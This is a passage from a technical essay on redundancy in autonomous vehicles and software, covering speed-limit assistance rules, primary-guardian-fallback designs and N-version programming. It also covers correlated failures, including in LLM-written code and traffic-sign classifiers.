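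The minimum rule is therefore sound when the choice is between 78 and 80, but not when it is between 30 and 108. A designer could keep the rule but add a floor, so that the car acts on the lowest reading but never drives more than 20 km/h slower than the traffic. On the motorway it would then do 88. However, the floor could make the car speed through roadworks, where the limit may really be 50 while everyone else passes the workers at 100.

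Mobileye makes a related distinction between reducing perception errors, which always makes a car better, and driving more slowly, which doesn't always. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest car would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out between them, but it would block the street. Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much of that risk is reasonable, which is sensible because no sensor can measure what is reasonable.

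### What other drivers reveal about the limit

In the speed-limit example, the speed of the traffic counted as a third reading of the limit, but it is informative mainly when the traffic is fast. A steady flow at 108 km/h past a sign that shows 30 is strong evidence that the sign doesn't apply. Congestion, rain or a sharp bend could explain a queue moving at 20 km/h, so slow traffic is almost no evidence of the legal limit.

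How strongly fast traffic counts against a 30 sign depends on numbers that nobody has for a given road. But suppose that half of the 30 signs a camera reports on motorways apply to the car, and that traffic flows at 108 past 1% of the signs that apply and 50% of those that don't. Once the car observes traffic flowing at 108, the chance that the 30 applies drops from 50% to 2%. The minimum rule makes no use of this evidence, because it treats 108 as another candidate for the limit and discards it for being higher.

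The speed of surrounding traffic doesn't establish how fast a car may legally go, though. Speeding laws have no exception for keeping up with other drivers, as Kitsap Daily News points out, and drivers might do 78 where the limit is 70, 80 or 90. Traffic speed will also become a less independent signal as more cars have speed assistance, because it will partly reflect those cars' readings of the same signs.

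### Camera against map

Speed assistance became mandatory on new cars in the EU in July 2024. To get a model approved, a manufacturer must pass two tests of how well the system determines the speed limit, one using signs that state a number and one on ordinary roads. In the European Commission's sign test, the car passes at least three speed limit signs whose positions are missing from its map, and it must display each limit within two seconds, so a system that relied only on a stored map would fail. The signs must be clean, undamaged and visible. The test does not cover the exit-lane problem, because testers place the signs so that the system never has several in view at once.

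The road test covers 400 kilometres of urban streets, country roads and motorways, at least 15% of it in darkness. The system must have the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. A car could therefore have the wrong limit for 40 kilometres and still pass. Errors count the same whether the reading is too high or too low.

The regulation also departs from the minimum rule when the system lacks information. Some limits depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. A system that can't take such conditions into account must assume the most common conditions in normal driving rather than those with the lowest limit. This is probably the right choice, since drivers can switch the system off and would soon do so if it assumed rain every day.

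Independent tests suggest that the approval test is lenient. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British centre that works for motor insurers, tested three cars. Thatcham scored them by distance, as the EU does, and by whether they displayed the right limit each time it changed.

| | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
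|---|---|---|
| Best car | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two scores are consistent if most errors are short. The worst car was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over only 8.7% of the distance. If all its errors began at a change, the average error covered about a third of the average distance between changes. For the best car, it covered about a sixth. Many of these errors may be late updates, which matter most when the limit has just dropped. Neither score separates readings that were too high from readings that were too low, so we can't tell from this test how often the minimum rule would have helped.

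It does show one way the rule would have done harm. All three cars displayed limits that don't exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A system that takes the lowest reading would discard the 100 but follow the 5. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out values that aren't legal in the country, and any system that favours the lowest reading needs to do this first. The filter wouldn't catch the exit-lane sign, because 30 mph is a legal limit.

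The worst performer, which Auto Express identifies as the MG ZS, did badly despite having two sources for the speed limit. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new European cars, says the hybrid version combines map limits with live camera images. Euro NCAP had judged the ZS's speed assistance "adequate", according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

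EVKX's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* explains that when the camera and the map conflict, the car has to determine which is current and whether the sign applies to its lane, its class of vehicle and the time of day. The EU tests the result and doesn't prescribe a method. Taking the lower value would work well for a new roadworks sign, because the camera detects the reduced limit before the map includes it. It would work badly when an authority raises a limit, because the car would follow the map's old limit until the next update, and manufacturers need to offer updates only once a year. After seven years they may charge for updates, so an old car whose owner doesn't pay could follow an outdated limit for the rest of its life. For these two sources, the more recent reading is a better guide than the lower one.

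### Choices with no cautious end

For speed, one direction is usually safer. But an aircraft's pitch has a safe range, with a stall above it and a dive below, so the lowest of three pitch commands is no safer than the highest. The median suits such a quantity because, if one of three readings is wrong, the median still equals one of the two good readings or lies between them.

The median can also fail when the car has to swerve. Suppose there is a wall ahead and the car can pass it on either side. One system proposes steering left, another right, and a third, which has missed the wall, proposes straight on. The median is straight on, and so is the average of left and right. Because the safe options lie on either side of the wall, any rule that blends proposals or looks for the middle may steer the car into it.

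Estimates of free space can sometimes be ranked by caution even when directions can't. Hanselaar and colleagues describe a design in which the car plans only through space that both its main and its backup perception mark as free. This applies the minimum rule to areas, since the smaller free area is the more cautious one. The planner steers around phantom obstacles from the start, so they rarely trigger an emergency stop, though the car drives more cautiously overall.

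The most cautious estimate of where the car can drive is the area where the separate estimates overlap, and the method fails when that area is too narrow for the car. If two estimates of a 3.5-metre lane are offset sideways by one metre, they overlap by 2.5 metres, which is enough for a car 1.9 metres wide. If they are offset by two metres, the overlap is only 1.5 metres and the car no longer fits.

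Another approach is to limit the action instead of adjusting the readings. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that caps steering force. The cap needs no complex perception and works in both directions. A driver can correct a mild drift out of the lane but not a violent swerve, so the cap prevents the errors the driver can't handle. If the car lets the driver look away, nobody is watching to correct the drift, so the steering system itself has to perceive the lane correctly.

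### Primary, guardian and fallback

For lanes and routes, Mobileye chooses one complete proposal rather than blending several. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call the method Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system predicts where the lane is, and the guardian only checks whether that prediction is valid. The car follows the primary's prediction if it is valid and otherwise follows the prediction of a separate system, the fallback.

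For a yes-or-no choice, this is the same as a two-out-of-three majority vote. To decide whether to brake, Mobileye uses a camera as the primary, a radar as the guardian and a lidar as the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, they form a majority, and the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must match one of them because there are only two possible answers, so the car again follows the majority.

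With lanes there are many possible answers, but the failures follow the same pattern.

| What is wrong | Guardian's verdict on the primary | Car follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Invalid | Fallback | Right |
| Guardian | Invalid, though it is good | Fallback | Right |
| Fallback | Valid | Primary | Right |
| Primary and guardian | Valid, though it is bad | Primary | Wrong |
| Primary and fallback | Invalid | Fallback | Wrong |
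| Guardian and fallback | Invalid, though it is good | Fallback | Wrong |

If all three are wrong, the car follows the primary's bad lane. The method therefore fails exactly when at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, as in majority voting.

This assumes that the guardian's two kinds of mistake are equally common, which a designer doesn't have to accept. Let p be the chance that the primary is wrong, f the chance that the fallback is wrong, a the chance that the guardian accepts a bad proposal, and r the chance that it rejects a good one. The probability that the car goes wrong is then pa + p(1 − a)f + (1 − p)rf, or about 0.03% when all four chances are 1%.

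A stricter guardian might accept only 0.1% of bad proposals but reject 10% of good ones. The car's error rate then rises to 0.11%, nearly four times as high as with the balanced guardian, because the car follows the fallback much more often and nothing checks the fallback. If the fallback is wrong only 0.1% of the time, both guardians give an error rate of about 0.012%. A cautious checker is worth having only if the fallback is considerably better than the system being checked.

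In a doer/checker design, one system acts and another judges its output. The checker needs its own perception of the road. Hanselaar and colleagues explain that a test that uses the main system's picture of its surroundings can't detect an object missing from that picture. They cite an analysis of supervised test drives in which faults caused 14% of disengagements of the automation. Another 69% came from functional insufficiencies, where the system worked as built but couldn't cope with the situation. A checker that shared the main system's perception would miss many of these insufficiencies.

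In simulation, a checker can prevent many collisions if it has a good alternative to switch to. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a car in which a machine-learned planner proposes a path, and a fallback layer substitutes another if the first would leave the drivable surface or hit something. The layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased passive behaviour by 29.5%. That looks like an excellent trade, although passive driving causes fewer problems in simulated traffic than on real roads.

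### Four designs for a motorway without a driver

In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (2026), Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues from the University of Florence and the company TTTech Auto compared voting with three doer/checker designs. They modelled a Level 4 motorway system, which drives without human supervision under defined conditions.

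The voting design has three complete driving channels. The channel-wise design uses one monitor to check both the main system and the fallback, while the layer-wise design uses a separate monitor for each. In the fourth design, AD-EYE, a simpler channel sets limits on what the main system may do. If the main system breaks those limits, a fallback takes over, but nothing verifies that the fallback's path is correct.

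In the model, every complex component, such as a planner or a monitor, fails once per 100,000 hours on average. Simple components like voters fail a tenth as often. The model includes no repairs. In the baseline, 30% of failed complex components issue wrong outputs and the rest stop producing output. A car that can't reach a decision carries out a stored emergency stop, which succeeds 85% of the time. The model covers each car's operation until the car has either stopped safely or entered an unsafe state.

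| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Time in service | Chance of a safe end in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Below voting with rare or moderate disagreement | Similar to voting with rare disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second | Short | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below channel-wise | Short | Highest |
| Voting, rare disagreement | Close to channel-wise, then falls behind | Among the longest | Lower |
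| Voting, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Higher than with rare disagreement |

The channel-wise design is the most cautious of the four, because any single failure makes the car stop. Its safety stays steady, while the designs that keep driving with a damaged system become less safe. But a private car driven an hour a day would take 96 years to reach 35,000 hours, and a robotaxi driven twelve hours a day would take eight. The early part of the comparison therefore matters most for a private car, and voting with rare disagreement is slightly safer than the channel-wise design in that period.

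Voting does so badly with frequent disagreement because healthy channels can propose different paths, leaving no majority, and the car then makes an emergency stop. Drago and colleagues set the rate of these disagreements at one per 10,000, 100,000 or a million hours. At the highest rate, a car has a 39% chance of at least one within 5,000 hours. In their model, 15% of emergency stops fail, so these disagreements alone give the car about a 6% chance of an unsafe end in that time, if nothing else goes wrong first. At the lowest rate, that chance is below 0.1%. Although stopping is the cautious action in this model, it is dangerous enough that stopping too often makes a car the least safe of all.

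When Drago and colleagues varied the emergency stop's success rate from 75% to 95%, how often cars ended safely changed most for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design. AD-EYE's results also show that time in service is a flawed measure. Its cars ran for longer when more failures produced wrong outputs instead of no output, partly because a faulty fallback could go unnoticed until the car needed it.

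The comparison depends on assumed failure rates, and Drago and colleagues present the differences as indicative only. It gives every complex component the same rate, which probably puts the doer/checker designs at a disadvantage, because judging a path should be easier than planning one.

The treatment of common-cause failures also limits what the results can show. In the baseline, events that disable two or more complex components at once account for 12.5% of those components' failure rate. Raising that share made the cars last longer. With three components that each fail at rate λ, of which a fraction q is shared, failures arrive at a combined rate of 3λ(1 − q) + λq, or λ(3 − 2q). This rate falls as q rises, so the first failure tends to arrive later, though a shared failure disables more components. The long-run balance between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed.

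That last result has little bearing on shared perception errors. In the model, after a common-cause event in the voting design, each channel can still either go silent or issue dangerous commands, and dangerous commands from two channels may differ. But a misleading road sign or a mistake in the specification could make all three channels produce the same wrong answer, which the voters would then pass on as a unanimous decision.

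## Independent failure and the record of N-version software

The one-in-a-million miss rate calculated earlier for the one-out-of-three rule assumes that the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not change the probability of a failure in another. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, independence requires that the radar miss only 1% of the pedestrians that the camera misses.

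Independent development, diversity and physical separation can make joint failures rarer, but they don't guarantee that channels fail independently. Independent development means that separate teams built the channels without consulting each other. Diversity means that the channels differ in sensor, data, design or team. Physical separation gives each channel its own housing, wiring and power supply, so that one short circuit can't disable them all. Even so, two teams that never meet can misread the same sentence of a specification, and two computers at opposite ends of an aircraft can run the same faulty program. People often infer independence from these precautions, which are easier to check, but finding out whether failures are independent requires running the channels on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

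### A hundred million hours from two sensing systems

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposed a car with two complete sensing systems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. Weast argued that if each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both will fail together only once in 100 million hours. Like BMW's channels, the design is attractive because it makes testing easier. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour rate for each system within a few months.

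The multiplication is valid only if the radar and lidar are as reliable when the cameras fail as they are at other times. If 1% of each system's failures had a cause that affects both, the two would fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as Weast calculated. To meet Weast's target of 10 million hours between failures, the systems could share no more than about one failure in a thousand.

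Testing the systems separately can't reveal such a cause, because separate tests never record a joint failure. Even if both systems ran side by side for 10,000 hours, the chance of observing a joint failure would be only 1%. Weast calls the systems independent but offers no data on how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write software to the same specification. The idea dates from the late 1970s. Some supporters hoped that voting among the versions would make up for testing each one less, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

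Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students to write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program, for a simple anti-missile system, read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs, compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

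The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

The overlap varied widely between pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Versions 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed together 15 times, only slightly more than the 11 expected by chance.

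The published counts can also be used to compare rules for combining the versions. The table gives averages over every possible pair and trio, counting each failure as a missed hazard that any correct version would have caught.

| Versions and rule | The system fails if | Failures per million inputs | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | It fails | 702 | 702 |
| One-out-of-two | Both fail | 13 | 0.36 |
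| Majority of three | At least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| One-out-of-three | All three fail | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Assuming that versions fail independently overstates the protection from the one-out-of-three rule by a factor of about 7,000. The rule still fails about 640 times less often than a single version and 33 times less often than a majority vote. These figures make the rule look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out false alarms and because many of the 241 results are intermediate values for which no answer is more cautious than another.

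Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic but can differ at limited precision. This mistake made versions fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared fault need not cause many joint failures.

Another fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. One version failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

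### What the advocates objected to

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment for years. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the critics' own experiments had also used students and small programs. In one of the UCLA experiments, the average version had failed on 27% of inputs, although those inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Another used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

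The critics also argued that their own experiments had produced different results. In one, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But Knight and Leveson were right that a count of identical faults doesn't measure independence, because unrelated faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this happen in their own programs, and they found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for joint failures.

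Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a better objection. He thought that only matching errors should count against the system, because a voter can detect the disagreement when two versions give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of flight controls, which need an answer at every moment, but less so of a system with a safe fallback. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, so two different wrong answers would only have delayed a train. However, Joseph's point doesn't help an agent that asks a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers to such a question are always the same.

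In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) raised a more technical doubt. The launch program contains many steps that return "true" if any of several conditions holds. A mistake about one condition affects the output of such a step only when all the others are false, so mistakes in different versions cause visible failures on the same inputs. Suppose that the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs, and that two versions independently get the remaining condition wrong 1% of the time. Each version then fails visibly on 0.1% of inputs, and both fail together on 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two visible failure rates gives 1 in a million, which is a tenth of the actual rate.

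According to Bishop, this masking could raise joint failures in the launch program by one or two orders of magnitude, which makes the program something of a worst case. The excess for pairs in the table is about 36-fold, so masking could in principle explain most of it. This limits how far the result extends to other programs, though the joint failures did occur. Taking a minimum also masks errors, so channels that each apply the minimum rule internally may fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest.

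### Twenty programs for NASA

Masking was less likely in a larger experiment. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers from four universities had developed and certified. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors and must identify which of them have failed. After two rounds of screening, the versions went through more than 900,000 further tests.

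The versions did not fail independently here either, and the sources disagree on how much voting helped. Bishop reports that the average trio failed only four times less often than a single version. Knight and Leveson's reply gives average failure rates of 0.6% for one version and 0.02% for three, a thirtyfold improvement. With independent failures, the rate for three would have been about 0.01%. The two accounts may have averaged over different operating conditions. Results also varied widely between trios. Voting masked every failure in most of them, but in about a tenth it removed no more than a fifth of the failures.

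*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, an analysis of twenty such programs, identified 61 distinct faults, of which only seven were shared. One of these appeared in 14 versions. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and better testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the NASA program again from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the teams' versions on 100,000 random inputs, and 30 of the 34 never failed (*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, 2005). But some old mistakes returned during development. Eleven of the American teams had forgotten to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and four of the Hong Kong teams did the same 17 years later.

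The four faulty versions failed together on 57 inputs. Independent failures at their individual rates would produce about 63 such inputs, so at first sight the independence assumption holds.

| Pair of versions | Joint failures | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |

The total was about right only because the deviations cancelled out. One pair failed together three times as often as chance predicts, and another pair never failed together.

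### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be its difficulty, meaning the share of all programs that people might write for the task that would fail on x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². On a random input, they therefore both fail with probability

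E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate expected under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Joint failures exceed the product of the rates because some inputs are harder than others, even though the model contains no copying, communication or shared training.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input causes half of all versions to fail, and that the other inputs cause no failures. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If versions failed independently, two of them would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times the rate under independence. The rate is higher because if one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

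Majority voting doesn't help in this example, because a majority vote of three versions fails on half of the hard inputs, just as a single version does, and adding more versions doesn't change that. Under the one-out-of-n rule, each added version halves the misses, to 0.25% of inputs with two versions and 0.125% with three. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, a majority vote would do worse than a single version, as with the pedestrians on the dark road.

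Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority-vote system would need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. They invented these difficulty figures because nobody had measured any.

Their model assumes that every team finds the same inputs hard. As Bishop recounts, Littlewood and Miller refined it in 1989 by letting difficulty depend on the team's method. For two teams using different methods, the probability of a joint failure is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of difficulty under the two methods. If inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

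Now suppose that each method has its own hard inputs, which make up 1% of all inputs and cause half of the versions written with that method to fail. If the two sets of hard inputs are identical, a version from one method and a version from the other again fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the sets share 1% of their inputs, joint failures are exactly as common as under independence, and if the sets don't overlap, the two versions never fail together.

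Bishop describes a real case of negative correlation. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system, and researchers later switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs. Some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. If 1 means "shut down", such a pair would never cause a one-out-of-two rule to miss a hazard, though it would cause some needless shutdowns. The researchers found these pairs only after the programs were written, so the result doesn't tell a designer which methods to combine.

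### Putting a number on shared failures

Engineers who need a quick estimate often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from common causes that disable every channel at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel misses a share m of hazards, one-out-of-three misses a share of about

βm + ((1 − β)m)³.

If each of three channels misses 1% of hazards and 5% of those failures are shared by all three, the system misses about 5 hazards in 10,000. Nearly all of these misses come from the shared failures, since independent failures coincide less than once in a million hazards. A fourth channel would therefore make almost no difference. If all failures were independent, the three channels would together miss only 1 hazard in a million.

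Shared failures also change the comparison with majority voting. The table uses the earlier example's false-alarm rate of 0.1% and assumes that 5% of false alarms are shared too.

| Rule | Misses per million hazards, none shared | Misses, 5% shared | False alarms per million safe situations, none shared | False alarms, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-three | 1 | 501 | 2,997 | 2,897 |
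| Majority | 298 | 769 | 3 | 53 |

With shared failures, one-out-of-three misses only about a third fewer hazards than the majority rule, compared with 300 times fewer when failures are independent. The ratio shrinks because shared failures add the same number of misses to both rules. The cautious rule still prevents 268 misses per million hazards, down from 297 with independent failures.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a common cause disables every channel. A β of about 2% fits the joint failures of pairs of versions in Knight and Leveson's data. With that β, the model predicts that three versions all fail on about 13 inputs per million, but the actual average was 1.1. Eckhardt and Lee, discussing another model, had doubted that a single coefficient could describe joint failures whose probability varies from input to input. A β estimated from pairs can therefore make a third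 channel look less useful than it is.

### Versions written by language models

Cost used to be a strong argument against N-version programming, but language models have largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, varying the agent, model and programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently.

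One mistake in geometry caused most of the joint failures. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in versions written in all three languages and by agents from several companies.

Majority voting among three versions lowered the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Voting worked well against rare bad versions, the worst of which failed more than 10,000 times, but did little against mistakes that several versions shared. Nearly a third of all possible trios still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each.

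In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases per problem. On the ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on the edge cases 72% did.

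To measure how much this reduces the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as the improvement from majority voting divided by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. A value of 1 means voting achieved the full benefit, and 0 means it achieved none. On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority of five did so 91% of the time. The effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 95%.

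| How the versions were chosen | Effectiveness with three versions | With five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that even those with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying flaw. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged.

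The measure is strict, because its baseline treats all tests within a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that any variation in difficulty will lower the effectiveness, even if the models have nothing else in common. Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence because the specifications are precise. That is plausible as far as ambiguity is concerned, but they also removed problems that nearly all programs solved or failed, so the remaining ones may have unusually many inputs on which some programs fail and others don't. They didn't test the largest models, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

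Using several versions can also be less reliable than using the best one alone. The most reliable pairing of models in the study, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97% with majority voting, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Those figures apply to voting, in which weaker programs can overrule a correct one. An agent that paused whenever its programs disagreed would act on a wrong answer only if all of them gave that same answer, but it would also pause whenever a weaker program alone was wrong.

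## Shared errors in learned models, sensors and maps

The programs in those experiments received exact inputs and only had to process them correctly. Redundant readings in a car or a software agent can fail together in more ways. They usually come from neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and which depend on sensors and stored data. The third premise, that the readings do not all fail together, holds only if no error from any of these sources makes all the readings wrong at once.

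### How signals come to share an error

Networks that learn from the same data tend to have the same gaps. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices and compared their errors. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations were strong among three quite different methods (random forests, XGBoost and generalized additive models). Removing a different input from each of eight models didn't reduce the correlations much, probably because the remaining inputs contained most of the same information.

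A model's architecture, the way it is built, also affects which errors it shares with others. On small photographs, two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, made very similar errors, but these had little in common with the errors of simpler kinds of model. Li and colleagues found more widespread correlations among language models they had adapted to classify financial news, and attributed them to the design that all such models share.

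Errors in training labels can spread to several networks even when the sensors work correctly. If annotators consistently fail to label children in pushchairs, every network trained on those images may learn to ignore these children, whatever its architecture.

Using different kinds of sensors avoids some of these problems, but the same surroundings can still degrade several of them at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause. Fog, rain and snow scatter light, which degrades both cameras and lidar. Radar is much less affected by weather and darkness, but water or dust on its surface can degrade it, and temperature changes can shift the calibration of both radar and lidar. A car with all three sensors is therefore better protected against fog than against a very hot day or a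 muddy road.

Two signals can also share errors because they come from the same type of sensor. Suppose a camera misreads 1% of road signs, half because of lasting problems, such as tape on the sign, and half because of passing glare. If a map company surveyed the roads once with the same type of camera, its map contains the same lasting errors. The camera and the map are then both wrong about roughly 0.5% of signs, 50 times as many as if their errors were independent. More survey runs would remove the glare errors from the map, but not the errors caused by tape.

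Drivers get the speed limit from signs too. If a road crew mistakenly puts up an 80 sign where the limit is 50, the camera reads 80, the next map update says 80 and the traffic speeds up. All three readings come from the same sign, so the lowest is no safer than the others. The database agent has the same problem if a script used host names to generate the list of production systems in the configuration file, because the list will omit a live database with "staging" in its name.

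### Image classifiers in 2021

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how much some of these factors matter. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and varied whether the two shared training images, architecture and the method for setting initial weights.

When the two networks were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for objects. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Adding a layer to one network or changing the initial weights made almost no difference. An extra layer is a much smaller change than switching to a different kind of model, which may explain why this result seems at odds with what Li and colleagues found about architecture.

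If two networks each miss a share p of hazards and their misses have correlation r, both miss the same hazard with a probability of about

rp + p².

Suppose two networks each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses have the correlation of 0.58 that remained after the networks learned from separate letters. Both would miss the same hazard in about 0.58% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their misses were independent. A one-out-of-two rule would therefore prevent only about 42% of a single network's misses, instead of 99%.

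Even a small correlation between channels' errors matters when each channel rarely fails. In BMW's illustrative example, each sensor misses roughly 0.2% of pedestrians. A correlation of 0.01 between two such sensors' misses would make joint misses six times as common as if the sensors failed independently.

Varying the inputs helped more than varying the networks. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. At least one network was right on 97% of digits, although none managed more than 82% alone. All five were wrong on the other 3%, still far more than the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

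These were toy tasks, and the networks failed far more often than would be acceptable for a car's sensors. The correlations don't necessarily apply to a radar and a camera that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. But they show that separate training and different viewpoints aren't enough to make errors independent.

### Three networks reading traffic signs

Road signs are closer to the speed-limit example. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three image networks of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same set of German traffic signs. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to test the system.

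Gao and colleagues rated every possible misreading from 0 (harmless) to 2 (could cause a serious accident). They compared a majority vote with a weighted vote, in which safer models count for more. They also tested two "soft" methods, which add up the probabilities the models assign to each sign. One counts all models equally, and the other gives safer models more weight. The table gives each system's accuracy, with the number of level 2 errors in brackets.

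| System | Original images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.3% (33) | 93.0% (52) | 46.9% (539) |
| VGG16 alone | 97.3% (20) | 96.5% (29) | 56.8% (195) |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.2% (16) | 97.3% (22) | 55.5% (118) |
| Majority vote | 97.9% (16) | 97.7% (15) | 61.7% (338) |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% (16) | 97.8% (22) | 60.7% (62) |
| Soft vote | 98.3% (15) | 98.1% (13) | 61.9% (66) |
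| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% (14) | 98.2% (15) | 62.2% (48) |

On the original images, combining the models helped very little. The best combination method made 14 severe errors and the best single model made 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier run with a different split of the images, the gap was larger, at 11 against 17. The majority vote was no better than EfficientNetB0 in either run.

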